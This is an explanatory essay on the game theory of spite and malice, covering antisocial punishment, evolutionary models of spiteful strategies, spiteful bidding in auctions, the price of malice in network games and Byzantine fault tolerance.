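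Rand and colleagues removed this restriction in 2010. Their players live on a grid and play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors, and can give up some of their own payoff to punish them. Players with low payoffs are more likely to die and be replaced by a neighbor's offspring. The main result, as Hauser, Nowak and Rand report in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, is that newly arising cooperators can't invade a population of defectors once defectors can punish cooperators. A few cooperators among many defectors receive far more punishment than they can inflict, so neither cooperation nor the punishment of defectors spreads.

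Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, also let players stay out of the game. These "loners" receive a fixed payoff, higher than they would get playing among defectors but lower than among cooperators. Without punishment, the population cycles. Defectors exploit cooperators until loners do better than defectors, and once most players are loners, cooperators can spread again.

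If cooperators alone can punish, and only defectors, the cycle tends to stop at cooperation. If everyone can punish anyone, it can stop anywhere, because defectors can punish loners and loners can punish cooperators. Rand and Nowak averaged the results over 100,000 randomly chosen sets of payoffs:

| Who can punish | Average share of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 34% |
| Cooperators, and only defectors are targets | 87% |
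| Anyone, and anyone can be a target | 34% |

In this model, the punishers' strategy succeeds because it stops rival strategies from spreading, whether or not the punishers enjoy anyone's loss. Punishment therefore protects whichever behavior is already common.

Frequent experimentation doesn't restore the benefit. Hauser and colleagues explain why, using the extreme case where players choose their strategies almost at random. Punishers of cooperators are then as common as punishers of defectors, so cooperators and defectors lose the same amount to punishment, and defectors stay ahead by the cost of contributing.

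Other models give different results. García and Traulsen (2012) found that cooperation can succeed if loners cannot punish cooperators. Hauser and colleagues tested a version in which loners could neither punish nor be punished, and found that cooperation failed when mutations were common. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012) argue in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* that punishment can increase defection when a population is divided into groups.

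*Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Antisocial punishers have their own free-rider problem, because a defector who leaves the punishing to others earns more than one who punishes. In the model, this weakens antisocial punishment enough that punishing defectors promotes cooperation again.

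These models do not reliably predict what people do in a laboratory. When Rand and Nowak modeled the game without the option of staying out, as most experimenters run it, defectors who punish cooperators were always the most common type, which is not what happened in Boston. The version with loners did better in a small online test, where people who stayed out of an optional game punished high contributors more in a later game they had to play.

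### Who should be allowed to punish?

Herrmann and colleagues found harsher antisocial punishment in countries with a weak rule of law, and in countries where people more readily excuse tax evasion or fare dodging. They see their results as a further reason for modern societies to leave punishment to the state. But the pattern is a correlation across countries, and their experiment did not test a central authority.

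In response, the Haifa paper argues that the case for central punishment is weaker if revenge is not the main motive. It suggests that groups could instead agree on minimum and maximum contributions. A central authority can also come under the control of people who would misuse it. In García and Traulsen's model (*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, 2019), coordinated punishment can emerge from individual interactions, but coordinated antisocial punishment can then undermine cooperation.

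Groups can also vote on whom their members may punish. When Ertan, Page and Putterman tested this in 2009, no group ever voted to allow punishment of high contributors, and most eventually allowed punishment of low contributors, which raised contributions. But a vote protects contributors only while most members want to protect them, and the result might be different where norm-keepers are the majority.

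Reputation could let players benefit from punishing free riders. EvoLudo's *Reward & Punishment*, an online guide to evolutionary games, presents a model in which players have a 10% chance of learning whether a partner punishes. Players sometimes exploit partners they know to be lenient, which gives punishers an advantage over cooperators who don't punish. This helps only if punishers are known for targeting free riders, because a reputation for punishing contributors would give others a reason to contribute less.

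A group can also expel a member, which removes that person's power to punish as well as their share of the project. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman let groups vote on expulsion in 2005, and the threat raised contributions to nearly 100%. But Parks and Stone, whose work the Haifa paper cites, found that group members saw high contributors as norm breakers and wanted to expel them.

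## Does refusing to deal with spiteful agents stop them from spreading?

Expelling someone takes a group decision, but each person can stop seeking out people who have harmed them. In some evolutionary models, this avoidance makes spiteful behavior more common, because spiteful agents then have fewer meetings but gain more from those they have.

### Why costly harm should die out

Suppose two agents meet and each stands to gain 1 point from ordinary dealings. Either can pay a cost c to destroy b points of the other's gain. Evolutionary theorists call this game the Prisoner's Delight because, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the antisocial choice always leaves the person who makes it worse off. With c = 0.2 and b = 0.8, an agent's payoffs are:

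| | Other is social | Other is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 1 | 0.2 |
| Spiteful | 0.8 | 0 |

"Social" here means only that the agent does no harm. In a large population that mixes at random, social and spiteful agents meet spiteful partners equally often and lose the same amount to them. Spiteful agents also lose 0.2 points of their own in every meeting, so they always earn less and eventually die out.

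The agents in these models have strategies but no motives. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes evolutionary spite from psychological spite. A strategy can be spiteful in the evolutionary sense even if nobody wants to hurt anyone.

Spite can spread if spiteful agents mostly meet social ones. Suppose that an agent meets someone of the other kind with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Spiteful agents still pay c each time, but they now suffer less harm than social agents do, by an average of b × r. They earn more when

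r > c/b.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton derived this condition in 1970, with genetic relatedness in place of r. In our example, c/b is 0.25. If half the population is spiteful and r is 0.3, spiteful agents average 0.52 points and social agents 0.48. Under random mixing, spiteful agents would average 0.4 and social agents 0.6.

The condition is hard for a rare strategy to meet. If everyone plays equally often and 1% of agents are spiteful, social agents can't play against them much more than 1% of the time. With our payoffs, even spiteful agents who never played each other would do better than social agents only if they made up more than 20% of the population.

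### Small populations and local competition

In a small population, a single spiteful agent can be a large enough share to come out ahead. If N agents all meet equally often and one is spiteful, each of the others meets it in one out of N − 1 meetings and loses an average of b/(N − 1) per meeting. The spiteful agent loses c per meeting, so it comes out ahead when b/c is greater than N − 1. With our payoffs, this requires a population of four or fewer. In a population of 50, the harm b would have to be more than 49 times c.

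Being ahead of others matters when individuals compete for a fixed number of places. An individual may have few competitors even if its species has a very large population, as when wasp larvae compete for food inside one host.

Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, describes two earlier models that express this reward for relative success as a formula. In Hilbe's model, agents interact and reproduce in random groups of N. Rearranging the formula shows that selection works as if success were an agent's own payoff minus 1/(N − 1) times the other's. This is the utility of a player with spite weight α = 1/(N − 1), which is 1 in pairs, 0.25 in groups of five and almost zero in large groups. In Morgan and Steiglitz's model, selection depends only on the difference between two opponents' payoffs, which corresponds to α = 1.

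In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) object to calling this behavior spite. Harming a competitor frees a place that the harmer's own offspring may take. They prove that indiscriminate harm evolves only when it leaves the harmer with more surviving offspring, which makes it selfish. True spite can evolve only if agents direct the harm at less related individuals, so that closer relatives benefit. Both ways of accounting predict the same behavior, so the dispute is about classification.

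When social dealings in the Prisoner's Delight become more valuable, a spiteful agent can destroy more. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (Heydon, 2022) examines this problem in finite populations, where raising the benefits of prosocial behavior can lead selection to favor spite.

Fixed networks, in which agents can't choose their neighbors, can also favor spite. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) gives results for every network of four agents. Three of these networks never favor cooperation, but they favor spite if it harms its target enough relative to the harm to the spiteful agent. Two others favor neither spite nor cooperation.

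### When agents choose whom to visit

In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021) let agents learn whom to approach. They ran 200 simulations and averaged the results. In each simulation, fifty agents, half of them spiteful at the start, played the Prisoner's Delight for a million rounds.

In each round, every agent visits one other agent and the two play. The more an agent has earned from visiting a partner, the more likely it is to return, though the effect of past payoffs fades by 1% a round. Occasionally an agent compares itself with another it often meets and copies the other's strategy if the other earned more per meeting in the last round.

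Agents always earn more by visiting a social agent than by visiting a spiteful one, so both kinds learn to visit social agents. Spiteful agents then get few visitors, but they keep visiting social agents and earn b nearly every time. Social agents receive many visits, some harmful, which lowers their average payoff. If b is large enough relative to c, their average falls below the spiteful agents' average, and social agents start to copy the spiteful ones.

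Every population ended up entirely social or entirely spiteful, and everyone in an entirely spiteful population earns zero. Spite took over when b/c was high enough, across a range of population sizes and imitation rates, and it could spread reliably from one individual.

Fulker and colleagues also analyze a simpler version, in which each agent makes one visit per round to a partner who offers the highest payoff. With our numbers, a lone spiteful agent visits a social agent, has no visitors and averages 0.8 points. Its host typically also visits one social agent and receives one social visitor, so it averages (1 + 1 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.73. The host will eventually copy the spiteful agent, which has no reason to copy the host. On average, spite spreads in this version when b is above 0.75, which means the harm is more than three times the spiteful agent's own loss.

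In a population of 50, the other 48 social agents average 1 point, so the spiteful agent does worse than almost everyone. It still spreads because agents compare themselves only with those they meet, and the only agent that meets it is the one it has just harmed.

Hamilton's condition does not account for this because it uses the same r for both kinds of agent. In the simpler version, spite spreads even though agents on average meet their own kind more often than by chance. The spiteful agent meets only social agents, while the social agents mostly meet one another.

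### What reverses the result

Agents in this model can choose whom to visit but can't turn visitors away, so the model shows that avoidance can fail but doesn't test outright refusal. If social agents could also refuse visits, a known spiteful agent would have nobody left to harm. Fulker and colleagues confirm that the result depends on visits being one-sided, because spiteful agents could not target social agents in the same way if each visit also changed whom the host preferred to visit.

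The result also reverses when agents copy whoever has the highest total payoff. In the example above, the host earns 2.2 points in total and the spiteful agent 0.8. When Fulker and colleagues had agents compare totals, spite quickly died out and every population became social. Totals seem the better measure when extra meetings bring extra wealth or offspring, though averages may be more realistic for people who judge a strategy by how a typical deal turns out.

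Slow forgetting protects the population too. When past payoffs faded by 0.1% a round instead of 1%, spite did not become dominant, even if agents learned very quickly from new payoffs. Agents who forget slowly keep visiting former partners who have turned spiteful. This hurts the visitors, but it also means spiteful agents keep meeting one another. In another variant, an agent's chance of being copied was proportional to its success. Spite still emerged fairly often, but less regularly.

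*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reports an experiment with people in which selfish behavior was contagious, but cooperation was not, in groups whose members had more control over their connections. This offers limited support for the idea that antisocial behavior spreads when people can choose their partners. The experiment was about selfishness, not spite, and people in these groups were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbors did.

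### Jokers in a public goods game

Purely destructive agents can help cooperators. In *The Joker effect*, Arenas, Camacho and colleagues (2011) added such agents, called jokers, to a public goods game. In one example, agents play in random groups of five. Each cooperator gives up 1 point to produce 3, and each joker does 0.4 points of damage. The cooperators and defectors share both the points produced and the damage equally, while jokers always get zero.

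In a population of cooperators, defectors earn more, so they take over. Once everyone defects, nobody produces anything, and damage from any jokers who appear pushes defectors' payoffs below zero. Jokers then spread. But a lone cooperator among four jokers contributes 1 point, keeps all 3 points this produces and loses 1.6 to damage. Its net gain of 0.4 points is more than the jokers get, so cooperation spreads and the cycle begins again. Without jokers, the population would end in permanent defection.

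If n is the group size, R the number of points a cooperator produces and d the damage per joker, this cycle requires

R > 1 + (n − 1)d.

In the example, the damage jokers do, d, must be below 0.5. If d is higher, jokers take over the population, and if it is zero, cooperators die out. Harmless jokers resemble the loners in Rand and Nowak's model of antisocial punishment, except that the jokers get nothing for staying out.

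In *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (2012), Requejo, Camacho and colleagues found the same cycles in finite populations under three imitation rules. When agents always copy a higher earner and new strategies appear very rarely, the population spends a third of its time in each state. Players in the example then average about 0.67 points, compared with zero under permanent defection. When new strategies appear often, defectors usually dominate.

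These results don't mean that a group would benefit from a few malicious members. Jokers in the model switch to cooperation when cooperators earn more, which an agent indifferent to its own payoff wouldn't do. If the number of jokers were fixed, an agent would gain by contributing only in groups where at least three of the five members were jokers. With fewer, defectors would still do better than cooperators, and everyone would suffer the damage. The model also makes a takeover by jokers look fairly harmless, because a population of jokers earns zero, just as a population of defectors does.

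### Can spite sustain fair offers?

*The evolution of fairness through spite* (Forber and Smead, 2014) studies a simplified ultimatum game in which proposers offer either half of the money or only 10%. Some responders accept either offer, while others reject the unfair one. The spiteful strategy is to make unfair offers but reject them when others make them.

A responder who rejects an unfair offer loses 0.1 while the proposer loses 0.9, so rejection can give the responder a relative advantage when r is greater than 1/9. If the responder rejects a fair offer, both players lose 0.5 and neither gains an advantage. Spite can therefore invade a population that makes and accepts unfair offers, but it works less well against people who make fair ones.

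Forber and Smead ran 10,000 simulations from random starting populations at each level of r. In a second set, each new agent had a 0.1% chance of mutating to a random strategy. The table shows the average share of fair offers at the end.

| Chance of being matched with a different type (r) | No mutation | With mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 34% | 6% |
| 0.15 | 61% | 47% |
| 0.20 | 56% | 41% |
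| 0.30 | 44% | 27% |

Above the threshold, most populations settle into a mixture of spiteful agents and agents who make fair offers and accept any offer. As r rises further, the share of spiteful agents grows, so fair offers become less common again.

The extra fairness comes with lower average payoffs. At r = 0.15, the formula for the mixture without mutation gives a population that is 54% spiteful. Agents who play once in each role then earn about 0.76 on average, compared with 1 in a population where everyone makes and accepts unfair offers, because rejections destroy nearly a quarter of the money.

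*Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* (2017) reached a similar conclusion with seven strategies in a finite population, where spite promoted fairness, while altruism inhibited it. Spite was weaker in larger populations, which fits the idea that relative success matters less when there are more agents.

Prejudice can also produce spite, even when agents meet at random. In the model in *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025), prejudiced agents make higher offers to one another and accept lower ones, and do the reverse with unprejudiced agents. When the size of this adjustment reaches half the gap between the high and low offers, the share of agents with a spiteful strategy jumps from almost nothing to about half.

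With offers of 0.1 or 0.5, two prejudiced agents with the spiteful strategy can reach a deal once they raise their offers and lower their demands by more than the threshold of 0.2. In large populations under strong selection, nearly everyone becomes prejudiced, so these agents have few others to harm, which makes the jump less alarming than it sounds. The model also does not show that spite leads to fair offers.

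*Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) models spite and fairness in sharing a renewable resource. In each round, the resource's owner offers a partner either half or 5% of a harvest. If the partner accepts, they harvest and deplete the resource, and if the partner refuses, it can recover. When the resource grows slowly, low offers and refusals are common while it is depleted. Fair offers become common after it recovers, because the two deal repeatedly and the partner can gain a reputation for refusing unfair offers. Harvesting then depletes the resource again. When the resource grows quickly, fairness emerges with little spite.

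In this model, a partner who refuses gives up a small harvest now but makes a larger one possible later, so even a self-interested partner might refuse if it is patient. By contrast, the Namibian herders' attacks in areas with poor grazing did nothing to restore the grass.

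## How much can malicious users cost a system built for self-interested ones?

Bidders usually can't choose their rivals, so they can't avoid spiteful ones. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, self-interested bidders bid their true values. Suppose two such bidders value an object at 10 and 6. The first wins, pays 6 and has a surplus of 4. If the second is spiteful and bids 9 instead, it still loses and pays nothing, but the winner's surplus falls to 1. The spiteful bidder risks bidding too high, however. If it bid 11, it would win and pay 10 for an object it values at 6, a loss of 4.

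The best bid depends on the spite weight α and on what the bidder knows. Suppose the spiteful bidder knows only that its rival bids truthfully and that the rival's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12. Bidding slightly more than b makes the rival pay more if the rival still wins, but it may also win the object for about b, a loss of b − 6. The two effects balance when b − 6 = α(12 − b), so the best bid is

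(6 + 12α)/(1 + α).

The spiteful bidder bids 7 when α is 0.2, 8 when it is 0.5 and 9 when it is 1. Bidding 9 instead of 6 costs the spiteful bidder about 0.38 on average and the rival about 1.13. The seller gains 1.13. The remaining 0.38 is wasted, because the object sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less.

### Which auction suits spiteful bidders?

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so self-interested bidders bid less than the object is worth to them. Brandt and colleagues found that spite makes these bids "more truthful" by raising them toward the true value. In second-price auctions, spite raises bids above the true value, by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of bidders. The table shows what a seller earns on average from two equally spiteful bidders with values between 0 and 12.

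| Spite weight α of both bidders | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Infinite (purely malicious) | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Between the two extremes, the second-price auction earns more, even when the bidders are only mildly spiteful.

Brandt and colleagues also found that telling bidders one another's values lowers the seller's revenue in second-price auctions and raises it in first-price ones. In a second-price auction, a spiteful bidder who knows that its rival will bid 10 can safely push the price up by bidding 9.99, but the rival can respond by bidding less. *Spite and Counter-Spite in Auctions* (Nishimura, Cason and colleagues, 2007) shows that the bidder with the higher value should bid below that value. If the spiteful bidder has an α of 1, a rival with a value of 10 can bid 8. Outbidding the rival would then cost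 the spiteful bidder 2 and take 2 from the rival, so the spiteful bidder gains nothing by trying, and the price can't rise above 8.

A seller can also design an auction for spiteful bidders. *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders* (Tang and Sandholm, 2012) describes one that sometimes pays the losers when someone else gets the object.

### Is overbidding spite or error?

People overbid in laboratory second-price auctions, and Morgan and colleagues argue that spite explains this better than the alternatives. Risk aversion could explain high bids in first-price auctions, but not in second-price ones, where it doesn't change a self-interested bidder's best bid. Spite raises bids in both. It also fits the finding that people overbid less in English auctions, where the price rises openly until one bidder is left, because in their model spiteful bidders there are less aggressive until only two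 remain.

Kagel, Harstad and Levin offered a different explanation for the gap between English and second-price auctions. In an English auction, bidders can see when they are about to pay too much. In a sealed second-price auction, they lose money by overbidding only when the second-highest bid lies between their value and their own bid. In the example with values from 0 to 12, someone who bids 9 for an object worth 6 would lose money only a quarter of the time, so the mistake could persist for a long time. Morgan and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why people overbid in the first place. A mistaken belief that bidding higher is a cheap way to win more often would explain it.

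Experiments with known values could help settle the dispute. If bidders are spiteful, the one with the lower value should overbid and the other should underbid, a pattern that a general tendency to bid too much would not produce. Live Science's *The Science of Spite Explained* describes an experiment by Kimbrough in which bidders learned the highest bid before a second round of bidding. Most spite was all or nothing, and about 70% of participants were consistent in how kind or spiteful they were. This behavior looks more like a preference than confusion. But a bidder who knows the highest bid can raise the price almost without risk, and a self-interested bidder would be indifferent to doing so. As with free destruction, the behavior doesn't show that people would pay to hurt a rival.

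### The price of anarchy and the price of malice

Computer scientists wanted to measure such damage in systems with many users. They already had a measure of the damage from selfishness, called the price of anarchy. It is the total cost to all users in the worst Nash equilibrium, divided by the lowest total cost they could achieve by cooperating fully. In a Nash equilibrium, no user can do better by changing only their own behavior.

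Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer's price of malice compares the outcome with malicious users to the outcome when all users are self-interested. It is the self-interested users' total cost in the worst equilibrium with a given number of malicious users, divided by the total cost in the worst equilibrium without any. A value of 2 means that malice doubles the cost. The malicious users' own costs don't count, because otherwise they could raise the total just by hurting themselves.

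A system can have a high price of anarchy and a low price of malice. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players could earn 6 points together but earn only 2 in equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 3. The price of malice is 1, because a self-interested player gets 1 point whether the other player defects out of malice or self-interest. Schmid (2007), in *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems*, recommends incentives such as taxes when the price of anarchy is high and protection such as logins when the price of malice is high.

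### A virus on a grid

Moscibroda and colleagues applied the measure to a game about computer viruses. In the game, n computers form a grid, and each is connected to its neighbors. Each owner can buy protection for 1 or risk an infection that costs L. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach. A computer in a connected cluster of k unprotected computers has an expected cost of L × k/n, so its owner buys protection if the cluster is larger than n/L.

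Suppose a grid has 10 columns of 1,000 computers, every second column is protected, and L = 10, so the critical cluster size is 1,000. Each unprotected column is a cluster of exactly 1,000, so its owners expect to lose 1 each and have no reason to change. An owner in a protected column would lose more than 1 by giving up protection. This is an equilibrium with a total cost of 10,000, the same as if everyone had bought protection.

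A planner could do much better by protecting every tenth row instead. That takes 1,000 protected computers and leaves clusters of 90, with a total expected infection cost of 810. The overall cost is 1,810, so the price of anarchy is at least 5.5. Owners do so much worse than the planner because they ignore the benefit their protection gives their neighbors.

Now suppose three computers in different protected columns are malicious. They claim to have protection but don't, and nobody else knows this, so nobody changes anything. If no other protected column lies between these three, the malicious computers join four unprotected columns into one cluster of about 4,000 computers. The virus is four times as likely to hit this cluster as a single column, and it infects four times as many computers when it does. The total cost rises to about 22,000, a price of malice of 2.2. A fourth malicious computer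 would connect all five unprotected columns and raise the cost to about 30,000.

Schmid (2008), in *Dynamics and Cooperation*, gives the general result for b hidden malicious computers and s self-interested ones. As long as b is below L/2 − 1, the price of malice grows in proportion to

1 + b²/L + b³/(sL).

The last term matters only when a sizable share of the computers is malicious. Once at least L/2 − 1 computers are malicious, the price of malice is proportional to L. The size of the network hardly matters, so if L is 10, four hidden attackers in the right places could also triple the cost of a grid of a million computers.

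Malicious users can also keep a system from stabilizing. Schmid considers attackers who repeatedly announce that they have bought or dropped protection, so that other users keep changing their own decisions. A single attacker can't keep this up forever in some networks, such as one where every computer connects to every other, but two attackers can in any network.

### The fear factor

The result changes if users know how many computers are malicious but not where they are. Schmid assumes that each user is extremely cautious and plans as if the malicious computers were in the worst possible places for that user.

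With three attackers, the owners in an unprotected column can no longer accept the old arrangement, because the attackers might connect that column to three others and raise the owners' expected cost to 4. In one new equilibrium, every second column is still protected, and three more computers in each of the other columns appear to be protected too, dividing each of those columns into four clusters of about 250. Wherever the attackers are, they can join at most four clusters into one of about 1,000, so nobody expects to lose more than 1.

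The total cost in this equilibrium is about 7,000, even when the attackers do as much damage as they can, compared with 10,000 without any attackers. Fear of attack has led owners to buy some of the protection a planner would have required. They protect only 12 more computers, but those 12 shield thousands of others.

Schmid calls the improvement the fear factor and defines it as 1 divided by the price of malice. He proves that it can never exceed 48/√π, or about 27. The true maximum is much lower for grids like the one in the example. Self-interested users never accept an expected cost above 1, since they could buy protection instead, so the total cost without malice is at most n. Schmid's construction shows that the worst equilibrium with known attackers costs at least half the number of self-interested users. When attackers are few, fear can therefore cut the cost of the worst equilibrium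 by at most about half.

The same reasoning shows why known attackers do no harm in the example. Users who have planned for the worst never face an expected cost above 1, so the total can't exceed the 10,000 it was before. Hidden attackers do so much damage because users underestimate the risk.

*The Price of Malice* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2009) claims an improvement only for "highly risk-averse" users. Users who planned for attackers in average positions would buy less extra protection, and attackers in more harmful positions could then push those users' costs above 1.

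The benefit also depends on what users care about. In *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (Janus, Skomra and Dziubiński, 2018), users also value being connected to others, and an attacker chooses where to infect the network. Malicious users can then lead others to buy too little protection, because someone who protects their own computer may still lose most of their connections if a neighbor's protection is fake. Janus and colleagues find that a designer can fix this by choosing the network's shape. In a large network with a protected core and everyone else attached to it, users' own choices can bring the outcome close to the best possible.

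### Malicious traffic

In a congestion game, many users, such as drivers or people sending data over the internet, each pick the fastest route from one point to another, and routes get slower as they carry more traffic. *Congestion Games with Malicious Players* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, 2008) adds a malicious player who controls a small share of the traffic and tries to delay everyone else as much as possible.

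"Congestion Games with Malicious Players" defines the price of malice differently, as the percentage rise in delay for each 1% of traffic that turns malicious, when the malicious share is very small, so zero means no effect. The paper criticizes the 2006 definition because it compares two worst cases that may come from different networks, and because each self-interested player in that model acts as if all the attackers were targeting them. Schmid's 2008 version avoids the first problem by comparing costs within the same network.

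The damage can be large. In one of Babaioff and colleagues' networks, ordinary traffic splits evenly among m short parallel routes, while malicious traffic takes one long path through all of them. Each malicious vehicle adds to the load on m routes instead of one. If a 1% rise in load raises the delay on a road by up to d%, the price of malice is d(m − 1). With five routes and d = 2, making 1% of the traffic malicious adds 4% to the load on every route and about 8% to the delay.

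Malicious traffic can also speed everyone up, which Babaioff and colleagues call the "windfall of malice". Their example builds on Braess's paradox, in which slowing down a road can shorten everyone's journey. This happens when a convenient road attracts so many drivers that they overload the roads leading to and from it, and all drivers would be better off if fewer used it.

In the windfall network, the malicious traffic takes a path that includes every road that slows down under load. This pushes some ordinary drivers onto roads with a fixed travel time, where they don't slow anyone down. For every 1% of traffic that turns malicious, the total load on the busy entry road falls by a third of a percent. The price of malice is −d/9, where d again measures how sharply delay rises with load. With d = 9, turning 1% of the traffic malicious cuts everyone else's travel time by about 1%.

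Sometimes traffic never settles into a stable pattern. Suppose two identical roads have delays that rise with the square of the load, and half the traffic is malicious. Ordinary drivers want to spread the load evenly, while the attacker does the most harm by crowding the road that most of them use. The drivers switch roads, the attacker follows, and the cycle repeats. In equilibrium, the attacker has to choose its road at random. Babaioff and colleagues suggest that the loss of stable traffic patterns may be the greatest harm malicious users cause. They also prove that a stable pattern always exists if delay rises at a constant or decreasing rate as load increases.

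Gairing (2008), in *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, studies a version with a limited number of players, each of whom may be malicious with some probability. A stable pattern may not exist in these games even when delay rises linearly, and no known efficient method can always tell whether a given game has one. Gairing also finds that malice can raise or lower the average delay.

### When does malice help?

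Both gains occur in systems where selfish users were already making things worse for one another. Computer owners bought too little protection, and drivers crowded the same roads. The attackers happened to push them the way a subsidy or toll would have. Jokers do something similar in the public goods game when they make defection unprofitable. Attackers bring no gain if they don't change what selfish users do, as in the one-round prisoner's dilemma.

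The fear factor appears only when users know about the attackers. In Schmid's model, attackers whom nobody suspects never improve the outcome. Drivers, by contrast, can react to attackers they don't know about, because they only need to notice that a road is slow.

The windfall also depends on the attacker being shortsighted. Babaioff and colleagues' malicious player picks the most harmful route given where everyone else is driving, without considering how they will respond. An attacker who foresaw the response could split its traffic across the routes in the same proportions as everyone else, which would leave the delay unchanged. A farsighted attacker therefore never has to make the others better off.

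Schmid suggests that designers might threaten users with malicious behavior to make them cooperate more. In the grid example, fear of malicious users lowers the total cost from 10,000 to about 7,000. A planner who protected every tenth row would lower it to 1,810.

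## What does Byzantine fault tolerance guarantee, and what does it assume?

In the virus game, three computers more than doubled everyone's costs by claiming to have protection they didn't have. Participants can do even more damage by telling different lies to different people. Since 1980, computer scientists have designed protocols, called Byzantine fault tolerant, that produce a consistent result even when some participants do this. These protocols work without rewarding or punishing anyone.

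### The generals' problem

Suppose several processors control the same machine and need to agree on the time. If all of them work, they can exchange clock readings and use the average. But a faulty processor can report one time to some processors and a different time to others, so the working processors compute different averages. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) analyzes this problem. Lamport later noted that before the paper appeared, people generally assumed that a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor.

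Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) presented the problem as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Several divisions of the Byzantine army surround a city. Their generals communicate only by messenger and must decide together whether to attack or retreat, but some may be traitors who want to prevent agreement. Lamport later wrote that the main reason for the paper was to give the problem this name.

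The problem comes down to how one general, the commander, can send an order to the others, the lieutenants. A solution must meet two conditions:

- **Agreement:** all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **Validity:** if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. Lieutenants who always retreat will agree with one another, and lieutenants who do whatever the commander tells them will obey a loyal commander. If a procedure meets both conditions, each general can take a turn as commander and send out an opinion. All loyal generals then have the same list of opinions and will reach the same decision if they apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote.

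### Why three generals can't tolerate one traitor

Take a commander and two lieutenants, Ruth and Omar. Their messages are oral, so a lieutenant can't prove what the commander's order was. Ruth receives an order to attack, but Omar tells her that he received an order to retreat. There are two possible explanations:

- The commander is loyal and ordered both of them to attack, and Omar is lying.
- The commander is a traitor who gave them different orders, and Omar is telling the truth.

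Ruth hears the same messages in both cases. Validity requires her to attack in the first case, so she must also attack in the second. In the second case, Omar has received an order to retreat, and Ruth tells him that hers was to attack. For all he knows, the commander is loyal and Ruth is lying, so he must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore act differently, which violates agreement.

Pease and colleagues prove that more rounds of messages don't help, because the traitor can keep the lie consistent. Settling for approximate agreement doesn't help either. Lamport and colleagues show that three generals can't guarantee both that loyal lieutenants attack within ten minutes of each other and that, if the commander is loyal, they attack within ten minutes of the time ordered.

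In general, tolerating f traitors with oral messages takes at least 3f + 1 generals. Nine generals can't tolerate three traitors, for example, because if they could, three generals could tolerate one, which is impossible. The three generals would act out the nine-general procedure, each playing three of the parts. A single traitor among them would then control only three parts, which the procedure could tolerate.

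### Four generals and one traitor

With four generals, a simple procedure works:

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order they received.
3. Each lieutenant now has three reports, counting the order received directly, and obeys the majority. A missing report counts as "retreat".

If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has at least two correct reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard. For example, if the commander tells two of them "attack" and the third "retreat", all three end up with the same reports, so they all attack.

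Larger groups repeat the relaying step, and the number of messages grows quickly. With ten generals and up to three traitors, delivering one order takes more than 3,000 messages.

Unlike reciprocity and gossip, the procedure works without anyone finding out who the traitor is.

### What signatures change

Written orders make the problem easier if nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without others noticing. Suppose a treacherous commander sends Ruth a signed order to attack and Omar a signed order to retreat. When they show each other the orders, both know that the commander is a traitor, because nobody else could have signed them. They can then follow a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating whenever the orders conflict. Signatures also prevent a treacherous lieutenant from inventing an order from a loyal commander.

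If the generals sign their messages, the loyal ones can agree on an order no matter how many traitors there are. A group that then decides by majority vote still needs more loyal members than traitors, which means at least 2f + 1 members when f are traitors.

A traitor can refuse to pass on a message, so this solution requires the other generals to know when to stop waiting for it. Lamport and colleagues therefore assume that messages take no longer than a known maximum time and that the generals' clocks roughly agree.

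### Slow or stopped?

On the internet, a missing message may mean that the sender has failed or that the network is slow. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) showed in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that if delays have no limit and even one participant may stop without warning, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the others will ever decide. This is true even if nobody lies and every message eventually arrives.

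In the proof, a state is undecided if the protocol could still end in either of two decisions, 0 or 1. The first step shows that at least one starting state is undecided. Suppose the participants' starting values always determined the result. A set of values that leads to 0 can be turned into one that leads to 1 by changing one participant's value at a time, so at some point a single change must switch the result. But if that participant had stopped before sending anything, the others couldn't know about the change and would have to make the same decision either way.

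The second step shows that unlucky delays can keep the group undecided forever. For the group to decide, some event has to settle the result. Suppose the result depended on which of two messages arrived first. If the messages went to different participants, both orders would lead to the same state. If they went to the same participant, that participant might stop right afterwards, and the others would have to decide without knowing the order. Fischer and colleagues use this to prove that there is always a sequence of deliveries that postpones the decisive event, even though every message eventually arrives.

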